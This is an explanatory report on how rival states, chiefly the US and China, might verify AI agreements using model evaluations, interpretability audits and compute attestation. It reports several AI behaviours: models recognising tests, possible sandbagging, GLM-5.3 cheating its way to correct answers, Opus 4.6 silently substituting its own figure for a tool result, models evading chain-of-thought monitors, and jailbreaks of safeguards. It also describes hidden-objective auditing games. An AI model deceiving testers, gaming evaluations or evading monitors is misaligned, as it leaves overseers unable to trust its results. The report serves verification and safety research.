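# Model evaluations, interpretability audits and compute attestation as tools for verifying AI agreements between rival states

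## What verification between rival states has to establish

In arms control, verification means checking that a state is keeping a rule it has agreed to, using evidence the state could not easily fake. Treaties on missiles and chemical weapons depend on it. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on advanced AI, but Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two have agreed to keep talking about AI safety and have proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. An alert system would be a small commitment compared with a limit on what each state may build or run, because a state that kept to the limit while its rival cheated could fall behind in a technology that both treat as a source of military and economic power.

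*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe the problem. Two players both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, yet each is tempted to cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can settle into cooperation, but only if each can tell when the other has cheated and can punish it. Verification lets states detect cheating. It may also deter a state from trying, and it lets an honest state show that it is honest.

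How much verification a state wants depends on what it stands to lose from a secret violation. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to wait decades until negotiators had worked out how to verify compliance. Harack and colleagues expect AI to be more like the chemical case, since states may see a hidden violation as an unacceptable danger. Developers want verification tools too. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways of pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

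### Why a promise about AI is hard to check

The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because nobody thought a state could hide a fleet under construction. An AI model is much easier to hide and to change. It is a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. One person can copy the file, carry it out of a building and store it under another name. Developers routinely change how a model behaves with a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, at a small fraction of the original cost, so a finding about the version in use in March may not hold for the one in use in April.

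The hardware is easier to see. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and satellites can find the buildings that house them. But a satellite image shows only a data centre's rough scale. It is hard to tell from outside whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers with a permitted one. Spies may learn more, but a government that publishes their findings may also reveal how they got them. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state watching from a distance cannot reliably verify rules about what another state computes.

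Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, give several reasons why testing a rival's products is not enough. Models that the rival uses in private, such as for cyber attacks, never appear on a public website. A dishonest operator might recognise the tester's questions or internet address and send back doctored answers. A model's answers also don't reveal its history, such as whether someone deliberately trained its safeguards away.

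Arms control has long faced the problem that absence is harder to prove than presence. A state can demonstrate an AI capability in front of witnesses, but it has no comparable way to show that it lacks a secret model. Verifiers therefore tend to start from declarations, the lists of sites and activities that each state hands over, and look for gaps in them. Chips help because their number is finite. The more of a country's known chips a verifier can account for, the less computing power is left for anything hidden, unless the country also makes chips in secret.

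### Two parties with opposed worries

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security, "prover" for the party whose models or chips are examined and "verifier" for the party that examines them. In a mutual agreement each state is both, so the United States has to be ready to grant in its own data centres whatever access it demands in China's. A sensible verifier assumes that the prover will cheat only where it would not be caught.

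The verifier needs enough access to catch that kind of opponent, while the prover needs to reveal as little as possible. The prover has to protect model weights that were very expensive to produce and that a thief could use immediately, as well as its training methods, its customers' data and, if its armed forces use the same systems, military secrets. Arms controllers call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has undermined verification before. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. The same tradeoff is one of the main reasons the biological weapons treaty has no inspections, because effective ones would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

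With AI, the verifier as well as the prover has secrets to protect, because a prover that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them.

Cryptography can partly solve this problem. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data, and the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. Some recent AI chips already have a version of this called a secure enclave, a protected area that runs agreed code on data the chip's owner cannot read. A verifier could put its secret questions in, a prover could put its secret model in, and only a score would come out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief of June 2025, warns that this confidentiality is unlikely to withstand everything a state can do. That weakens the method but doesn't make it worthless,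 because working treaties have never required certainty. US Secretary of State George Shultz judged the checks in the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles good enough, even though he testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

### From a broad aim to four questions

If two governments agree that AI should not make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, inspectors can't check compliance until someone restates the agreement in terms of things they can measure. Baker and colleagues sketch how to do this for several aims. A limit on military AI, for instance, could become a limit on the use of weapons data in training. A suitable rule for keeping dangerous models out of use would be "no model above an agreed size is deployed, even internally, until it has passed an agreed set of evaluations".

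In that sentence, "above an agreed size" could refer to the amount of calculation that went into training, and it exempts small projects. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, because policing anything smaller could mean intruding on consumer hardware. "Even internally" covers a company or army that uses its best model privately without releasing it. This part of the rule is the easiest to cheat on, because training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, but running the finished model for a handful of people takes far fewer chips. Baker and colleagues concede that even a small deployment may be dangerous. "An agreed set of evaluations" means that compliance depends on scores. A good score may not mean that a model is safe, so two states could verify the rule perfectly and still find that it missed its purpose.

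To know that the rule is being kept, a verifier has to answer four questions. They follow a scheme that Baker and colleagues adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

1. Does the model pass? The prover may submit a dangerous model quite openly and hope that the tests miss the danger.
2. Is the tested model the one in use? The prover may submit a tame version for testing and run a different one.
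3. Is the declared work all that the chips did? A data centre on the prover's list may be training a model that is not on the list.
4. Is anything undeclared? There may be chips, or whole data centres, that the verifier has never heard of.

If the answers to all four questions are good, no route remains for a large-scale violation. If one answer is doubtful, the other three lose most of their value, since a cheat needs only one route. Baker and colleagues put this in terms of probability. A prover that wants to stay hidden will pick the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance on that route. If the chance is 90 per cent at three of the questions and 20 per cent at the fourth, the arrangement catches about one cheat in five. The estimate leaves out a prover that commits a small violation on each route, which could add up to a large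 one.

### The tools and the questions they address

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model to measure what it can do or tends to do. To find out whether a model could help with a cyber attack, the tester asks it to break into practice systems and counts how often it succeeds. Evaluations address the first question, and the example rule depends on them directly. They need little access, because the tester can send in tasks and read the answers without holding the weights. But they only record performance on one occasion, and a model that does badly may lack the ability or may be holding back.

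An interpretability audit tries to resolve that ambiguity by examining a model's weights and internal activity for signs that the model has knowledge its answers conceal, or that it recognises when it is being tested. The audit also addresses the first question, as a check on the evaluations. It needs much deeper access than they do, to the model internals that the prover most wants to protect. The science is also young, and in 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged interpretability techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party.

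"Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they do. An attestation is a signed statement from a piece of hardware about what it is or what software it is running. The signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip, so a verifier can tell a genuine statement from a forged one as long as nobody has extracted the key. Attestation addresses the second question and part of the third. Combined with a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, it could show that the model running in a data centre is the one that was tested. A new version of the model has a new fingerprint, so the parties would also have to agree on how much a developer may change before the model must be tested again. The UN board counted compute among the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers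 do, because large clusters are detectable, computing power can be measured, and governments can deny people chips but not ideas. However, the chips sit in the prover's own buildings, where its engineers can tamper with them.

Answering the rest of the third question requires other methods. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network, then rerunning declared work on computers that each side trusts and checking whether the results match. The three main tools offer very little help with the fourth question, because an undeclared chip sends no attestations to the verifier and nobody can evaluate or audit a model without knowing that it exists. Finding undeclared chips and models depends on satellites, intelligence agencies, records of chip sales and employees willing to talk, and by the arithmetic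 above, excellent tests and chips cannot make up for a poor search.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Safe AI Forum, which organises a series of international dialogues on AI safety, sorts the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The labels suggest a division by whether the verifier relies on people with access, on mathematics, or on chips and the buildings around them. The UN board had made a similar distinction a year earlier between audits led by humans, software records that are hard to falsify, and hardware. On that reading, evaluations and interpretability audits belong mainly under oversight, commitments under proof, and attestation under infrastructure, although any working system would mix them. Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary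 and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The paper's twelve authors include researchers from both countries, which is perhaps as significant as the scheme itself.

### Is it feasible, and does trust have to come first?

The most quoted finding of the Oxford report is that states could verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Harack and colleagues reached it under assumptions chosen to make the task hard, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. However, the agreements that the report rates as verifiable today are mostly less demanding ones, such as pooling resources for a shared project or, with political limits, sharing knowledge of AI risks. For rules on what data centres compute, which include the example rule, the rating is "No" today and "Yes"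 after five years of serious effort. One version of that effort would put purpose-built verification hardware into data centres and set up a neutral data centre, secured by both sides, to run the sensitive tests. For AI-enabled weapons, the rating rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

Expert estimates collected by the UN board for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, surveyed the work since then in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and found the technical tools not ready to deploy. According to the post, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would allow the data centres to be switched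 back on.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that rivals can cooperate before they rebuild trust, contrary to what diplomats often say. Cold War arms control used seismic monitors, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to count on the other's good intentions. Dong sees the same need on both sides now. Beijing finds it hard to separate safety tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while a pledge of openness that no outsider can check offers Washington little reassurance. Dong proposes that Chinese, American and other scientists jointly build the technical means of checking while trust is still scarce.

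The Cold War precedent supports this only up to a point. Harack and colleagues note that until the missile treaty of 1987, nuclear arms agreements relied on what each side could observe for itself, for example by satellite, without the other's permission. Hardly anything about AI computation can be observed that way, so the prover has to admit inspectors, accept devices in its data centres or help build a neutral data centre. States may be able to do this without trusting each other, but they have to want an agreement, and Harack and colleagues say that their forecast depends on political will. Dong expects AI to remain political even with verification, as governments will still dispute where the red lines lie and where the test data come from. Dong also argues that a single certificate is not enough, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise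 a test. Checking therefore has to be continuous, independent and designed by both sides.

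## Model evaluations: what testing a rival's model can show

If two states agree that no large model may go into use until it has passed a set of evaluations, they still have to agree on the evaluations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a state might test a rival's model to check that AI is advancing slowly or to confirm a claim about the model. The tester needs to have the right model, both states need to keep their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is meant to measure. American testers already have most of the access they need to many Chinese models, because the developers publish the weights. Their results give an idea of how much a test can establish when access is not an obstacle.

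### From a danger to a score

Testers first choose which danger to test for. Cyber attacks are convenient because testers can run the whole attack on computers and record whether it worked. Biological weapons are harder to test for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put sensitive biology questions to a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, but according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI scored only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

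Evaluators next write tasks. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns points for each stage it completes, from crashing the browser to taking control of it. Another test, "The Last Ones", uses a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

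A model may do well on public tasks because its training data included the answers, so CAISI keeps some of its tests private. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On one of its private software tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Two states writing tests together would also have to make the tasks equally hard in English and Chinese, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests of weapons-related abilities can themselves expose national security information.

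Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They vary the wording of the question, the tools the model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Small choices can change the scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asked for little more than an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence in a fixed format. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without that prompt.

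Refusals can also hide ability, because a model that declines to write an exploit scores nothing even if it could have written one. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of the American models without their developers' usual external filters, but it left in place the refusals trained into the models. Such refusals may not be much of a barrier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results point the same way, since GLM-5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks.

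A model can get the right answer in the wrong way. GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating in tests by the security firm Irregular (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It earned all of those points for the earlier stages. It did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. Kimi K3 might therefore breach an agreement that limits points, but it would comply with one that limits only how often a model reaches the most serious stage.

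Finally, the testers compare the score with the threshold in the agreement. Here, a model "passes" if its score on a dangerous ability is below that threshold.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

An evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but verifying a treaty that caps dangerous abilities requires an upper bound. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, other tools or more time. Testers try only some of the possible methods, so, leaving aside luck and cheating, their best score can't be higher than the best score any method could get from the model. If their score is over the treaty's limit, the model is over it too, but a score under the limit doesn't show that the model complies.

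Two models with the same design can differ widely in capability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Their designs are identical, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), but GLM-5.3 went through more post-training, the stage that shapes a model's skills after it has learned from its main body of data. In Z.ai's own tests, this more than doubled the ExploitBench score, to 54.4 per cent, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reported. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

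A treaty could catch this particular change, because a careful verifier would insist on a new test for GLM-5.3. But a verifier who had tested only GLM-5.2 in June would have had a poor idea of what its owner could turn it into by August. Although a small criminal group might not manage that much extra training, a state could, and the state is the party under suspicion in a treaty.

The number of attempts matters too. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If a model's true chance of success is one in ten per attempt, a tester who stops after ten attempts has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of recording no successes, while an attacker with a larger budget could keep trying.

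Tests can also overstate a model's ability. A model may cheat or have seen the answers, and "The Last Ones" is easier than a real network because nobody is defending it. So even a result that suggests a violation needs some inspection before one government accuses another of breaking a treaty. Testers can read the record of a successful attack to check that it was genuine, but a failed attempt leaves no comparable record of what the model might have done with better help.

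### How close to a limit a test can measure

Even perfect elicitation would leave sampling error, because testers can set only some of the possible tasks. Suppose a treaty allows a model to solve no more than 35 per cent of tasks of a certain kind, and the model solves 60 of the 200 it is given, or 30 per cent. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which here is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7/200, or about 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times as large, about 6 points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anything from 24 to 36 per cent. That range includes rates above 35 per cent, so the test doesn't establish that the model is within the limit, even though its score is.

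If a treaty used the raw score without the margin, a model with a true rate of 38 per cent, which is in breach, would score below 35 per cent about one time in six. If the prover could retake the test twice with fresh tasks, its chance of passing at least once would be over 40 per cent.

The parties could instead require the whole margin of error to lie below the limit, so that a model passes only if it solves no more than 57 of the 200 tasks. This catches more cheats but also fails more honest developers. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent, comfortably within the limit, would fail about two times in three. The two states may well disagree about whether to risk missing cheats or failing compliant models.

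Adding tasks narrows the margin slowly, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it to 3 points takes 800 tasks, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 8,000. Good tasks are expensive because experts have to build and test them. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent on one of its larger cyber tests, which has 285 tasks. The standard error was 2.9 points, which gives a range of roughly 34 to 45 per cent. The joint test of Kimi K3 based its estimate of overall cyber ability on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and UK AISI and CAISI warned that this made the margin wider than for other models.

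The formula covers only luck in the choice of tasks. Differences in how testers set up a test can be just as large. CAISI's own assessment gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint report, about two weeks later, gave it 24 per cent. The gap is more than twice the published standard error, and the joint report does not explain it. The gap hardly matters in a comparison with the strongest American models, which average 76 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), but the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a treaty limit of 23 per cent.

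A workable threshold would therefore have to be far from the scores that permitted models usually get. The test might also have three outcomes, with a band of scores between a clear pass and a clear breach where the parties run more tasks. The band would have to be wide, but a model improving as fast as GLM did in the summer of 2026 could still cross it between tests.

### What the United States already tests

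CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025 without needing their developers' consent. It started with DeepSeek's models, then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which it rated the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. In spring 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July. In its most recent assessment, published on 17 September 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

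GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. To assess it, CAISI downloaded the weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's online service. It first checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model from December 2025, and on cyber tasks about as well as one from February 2026.

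When testers run the model on their own machines, the developer can't doctor the answers, as it could through an online service. But the test covers only the file that the developer chose to publish. Z.ai could be serving its customers a different version, and China's armed forces could be using something else.

The testing of Kimi K3 shows how much easier evaluation is when the testers have the weights. When the results came out on 23 July, Moonshot had released the model but not yet its weights, which it had promised by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. On the practice network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

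These tests serve American policy as well as measurement. When the first DeepSeek results appeared, NIST, CAISI's parent standards agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying they made clear that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and its mandate, which NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating adversaries' systems and securing US dominance of international standards. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) proposes testing Chinese models as part of a policy of restricting them. Passing the tests might not help a Chinese company much. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

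Beijing does not appear to have answered the assessments officially, though some Chinese commentary is hostile to the wider policy. In September 2026 the business site Huxiu published a translation of an American think-tank report recommending that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The translation's introduction, in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), treats such security warnings as a way of lobbying the US government to suppress China. It was not a reply to CAISI, and not all of CAISI's findings have favoured American companies. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Still, Chinese negotiators would have reason to refuse a treaty that left the scoring to a centre with that mandate.

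A treaty would also change the developer's incentives. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores, and foreign testers largely confirmed them. If a treaty capped hacking ability, Z.ai would want a low score. Nobody has yet tried the existing testing methods on a developer that has this incentive and the support of a government.

### Open Chinese models and closed American ones

China can't test the leading American models the way CAISI tests Chinese ones. Leading Chinese models are often open-weight, but the leading American ones are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through an online service. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models on the institute's cyber tests have consistently been closed, and that recent open ones performed about as well as closed models released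 four to seven months earlier.

A Chinese tester could use the public version of an American model, but the developer's filters would block some of the dangerous tasks and make the score too low. CAISI tested versions without those filters. The asymmetry therefore goes beyond who holds the weights, because the US government can also test versions of American models that foreign customers don't get.

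Researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, see open models as a promising place for the two countries to start cooperating. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model and check it against a standard, so neither government has to trust the other or build special facilities. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and American companies publish some too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4.

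The argument is strong, but only for models that are already public. A treaty about the most dangerous systems would also have to cover closed American models and any that China keeps private. A developer can also delay or reverse a decision to publish weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do more safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If only companies that published their weights faced foreign tests with legal consequences, the treaty would give them a reason to stop publishing. Treating open and closed models equally requires some way of testing closed weights without handing them over.

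### Models that behave differently under test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they look for it partly in the chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its chain of thought that its scenario was probably fictional.

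Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, although recognition doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to mention that it was being tested. Astra also writes fewer notes, so it may recognise tests even more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this weakened Apollo's own results.

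A model that quietly did worse on some tasks would cause a verifier more trouble. Suppose testers write two sets of coding tasks that are equally hard but described as serving different purposes, each large enough to rule out luck. A model completes 16 per cent of the first set and 10 per cent of the second. The first score would put it over a treaty limit of 13 per cent, and the second would put it under. Testers who had both sets would see the gap and could look for the cause, but a verifier with only the second set might well take 10 per cent for the model's best.

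A state that wanted a low score could try to produce such behaviour on purpose. Reading the model's chain of thought might not expose it, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra-class models could evade chain-of-thought monitors when researchers instructed them to try. Verifiers can make a low score harder to fake by presenting the same task in several forms and looking for unexplained differences in the results, or by making tests resemble ordinary work. These methods can reveal a problem, but even a consistent score across every version would set only a lower limit on what the model can do.

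### Using evaluations before a treaty can rely on them

All this supports the objection that evaluations are too immature for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart raised it in 2024, warning that many important properties of AI systems might remain impossible to verify even if states solved the problems of security and authenticity. The basic methods are still changing. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much help an AI system gives its users. It would be odd to base a binding limit, backed by accusations and sanctions, on a measurement whose rules are still in draft.

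But governments can exchange evaluation results without attaching a limit to them. Loke and Casper propose a US-China technical working group that would meet regularly to share its main concerns and best practices, and might later work towards common standards for high-risk open models. The lower-limit problem is much less serious for this purpose. If one country finds that a freely available model can take over a company network, that finding is useful to the other even if the model could do more. The alert system that Washington and Beijing have discussed would need findings of this kind. There is also less reason to rig the tests when a high score brings no penalty.

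China could contribute domestic work to such an exchange. Loke and Casper note that China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and that a leading think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The two sides could begin by running the same public test on the same open model and trying to explain any difference in their scores. Judging by CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2, even this would probably take some work.

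Sharing results would not verify anything about a model that a state kept secret, and each government could withhold its most alarming findings. Loke and Casper also see a temptation to turn safety standards into weapons. A working group would at least give the two governments practice at measuring the same thing in the same way, which they would need before agreeing on a number to put in a treaty.

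## Interpretability audits: what inspecting a model's internals adds

A low score leaves a verifier unsure whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it, and correct answers can mislead too. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Anyone marking only the answer would have given it full credit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports signs in the model's internal activity that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own figure.

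Testers can sometimes see how a model reached its answer by reading its chain of thought, but the chain of thought is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Three ways to read internal activity

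A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. To record activations, an auditor has to run the model's weights or work on a machine that runs them, which public chat services don't allow. American auditors can already record activations from China's open-weight models, but closed models would require some form of protected access.

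The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property. Auditors testing for deception first collect passages they know to be deceptive or honest and record the model's activation *h* for each passage at one layer. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for the deceptive passages and low for the honest ones. Finally, they compute the same score for new text and flag anything above a chosen threshold.

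To check a probe, the auditors run it on labelled passages they didn't use to fit it, and count the misses and false alarms. This measures the error rate only for text that resembles those passages, and a state's model might conceal things in a way the examples don't cover. But probes take so little compute that they can run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat on tasks to get a higher score, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

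Auditors have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need that decision, or any labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here each *d* is a feature and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "criticism of government regulation". The auditor gets a list of named features for each token.

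The rebuilding error measures how much of the activation the dictionary has captured, but not whether the features' names are right. To check the names, researchers may also strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the name would suggest. Gaps in the dictionary are a harder problem. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no feature at all, and the auditor gets no warning that it is missing.

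Some researchers doubt that the dictionary is necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first separating their activity into features. If that holds up, auditors could study the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

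### Turning activity into text

The newest tools give their output in words. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the model's final step to an activation from the middle of the model, which gives a list of likely words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a related method that more reliably identifies the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Activation oracles are models trained to answer an auditor's questions about an activation.

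The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs without needing a specific question. It uses two altered copies of the model under inspection. The first, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the recreated one.

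Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance in the activations that their reconstructions explain, where zero is no better than always guessing the average activation and one is perfect. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions do carry information about the activations. But a description can score well and still contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the tool's description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

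An auditor can catch that kind of mistake by looking at the passage, but a statement about what a model was planning or suspected is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than those about details, and that true statements were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether editing a description and feeding the result back into the model would change its output. When a model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse. The new rhyme followed the edit about half the time, so the descriptions have some connection to what the model does next.

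For treaty purposes, the most useful finding is that a model's internals can show signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations on the company's website. In a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, the figure was 16 per cent, even though the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning.

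Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the conditions and checked whether the tool's readings moved as expected. When they rewrote 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests, the signs of recognition fell or stayed level in every one. That supports using the tool to choose the more realistic of two tests, but it doesn't make 26 per cent an estimate of how often the model recognised a test. In one scenario the tool detected less recognition than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from a very long answer.

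The method also requires a lot of computing power and access to the model's weights, which the auditor must copy and retrain. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The tool then writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Covering every token is therefore impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

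### Blind audits

Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which they hide a trait in a model and ask people who don't know the trait to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model on invented research documents about 52 quirks that reward models, the automatic graders used in AI training, supposedly prefer. Then they trained it to act on 47 of those quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason. As Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*, three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective, which was to please the graders. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model.

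The successful teams could also search the training data, so this result can't be credited to the interpretability tools alone. Later in 2025, another Anthropic group repeated the audit with AI agents instead of human teams. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text without those documents. The autoencoder may have helped largely by letting the agents search for incriminating documents. A state that had trained a model to deceive inspectors would be very unlikely to give them those documents.

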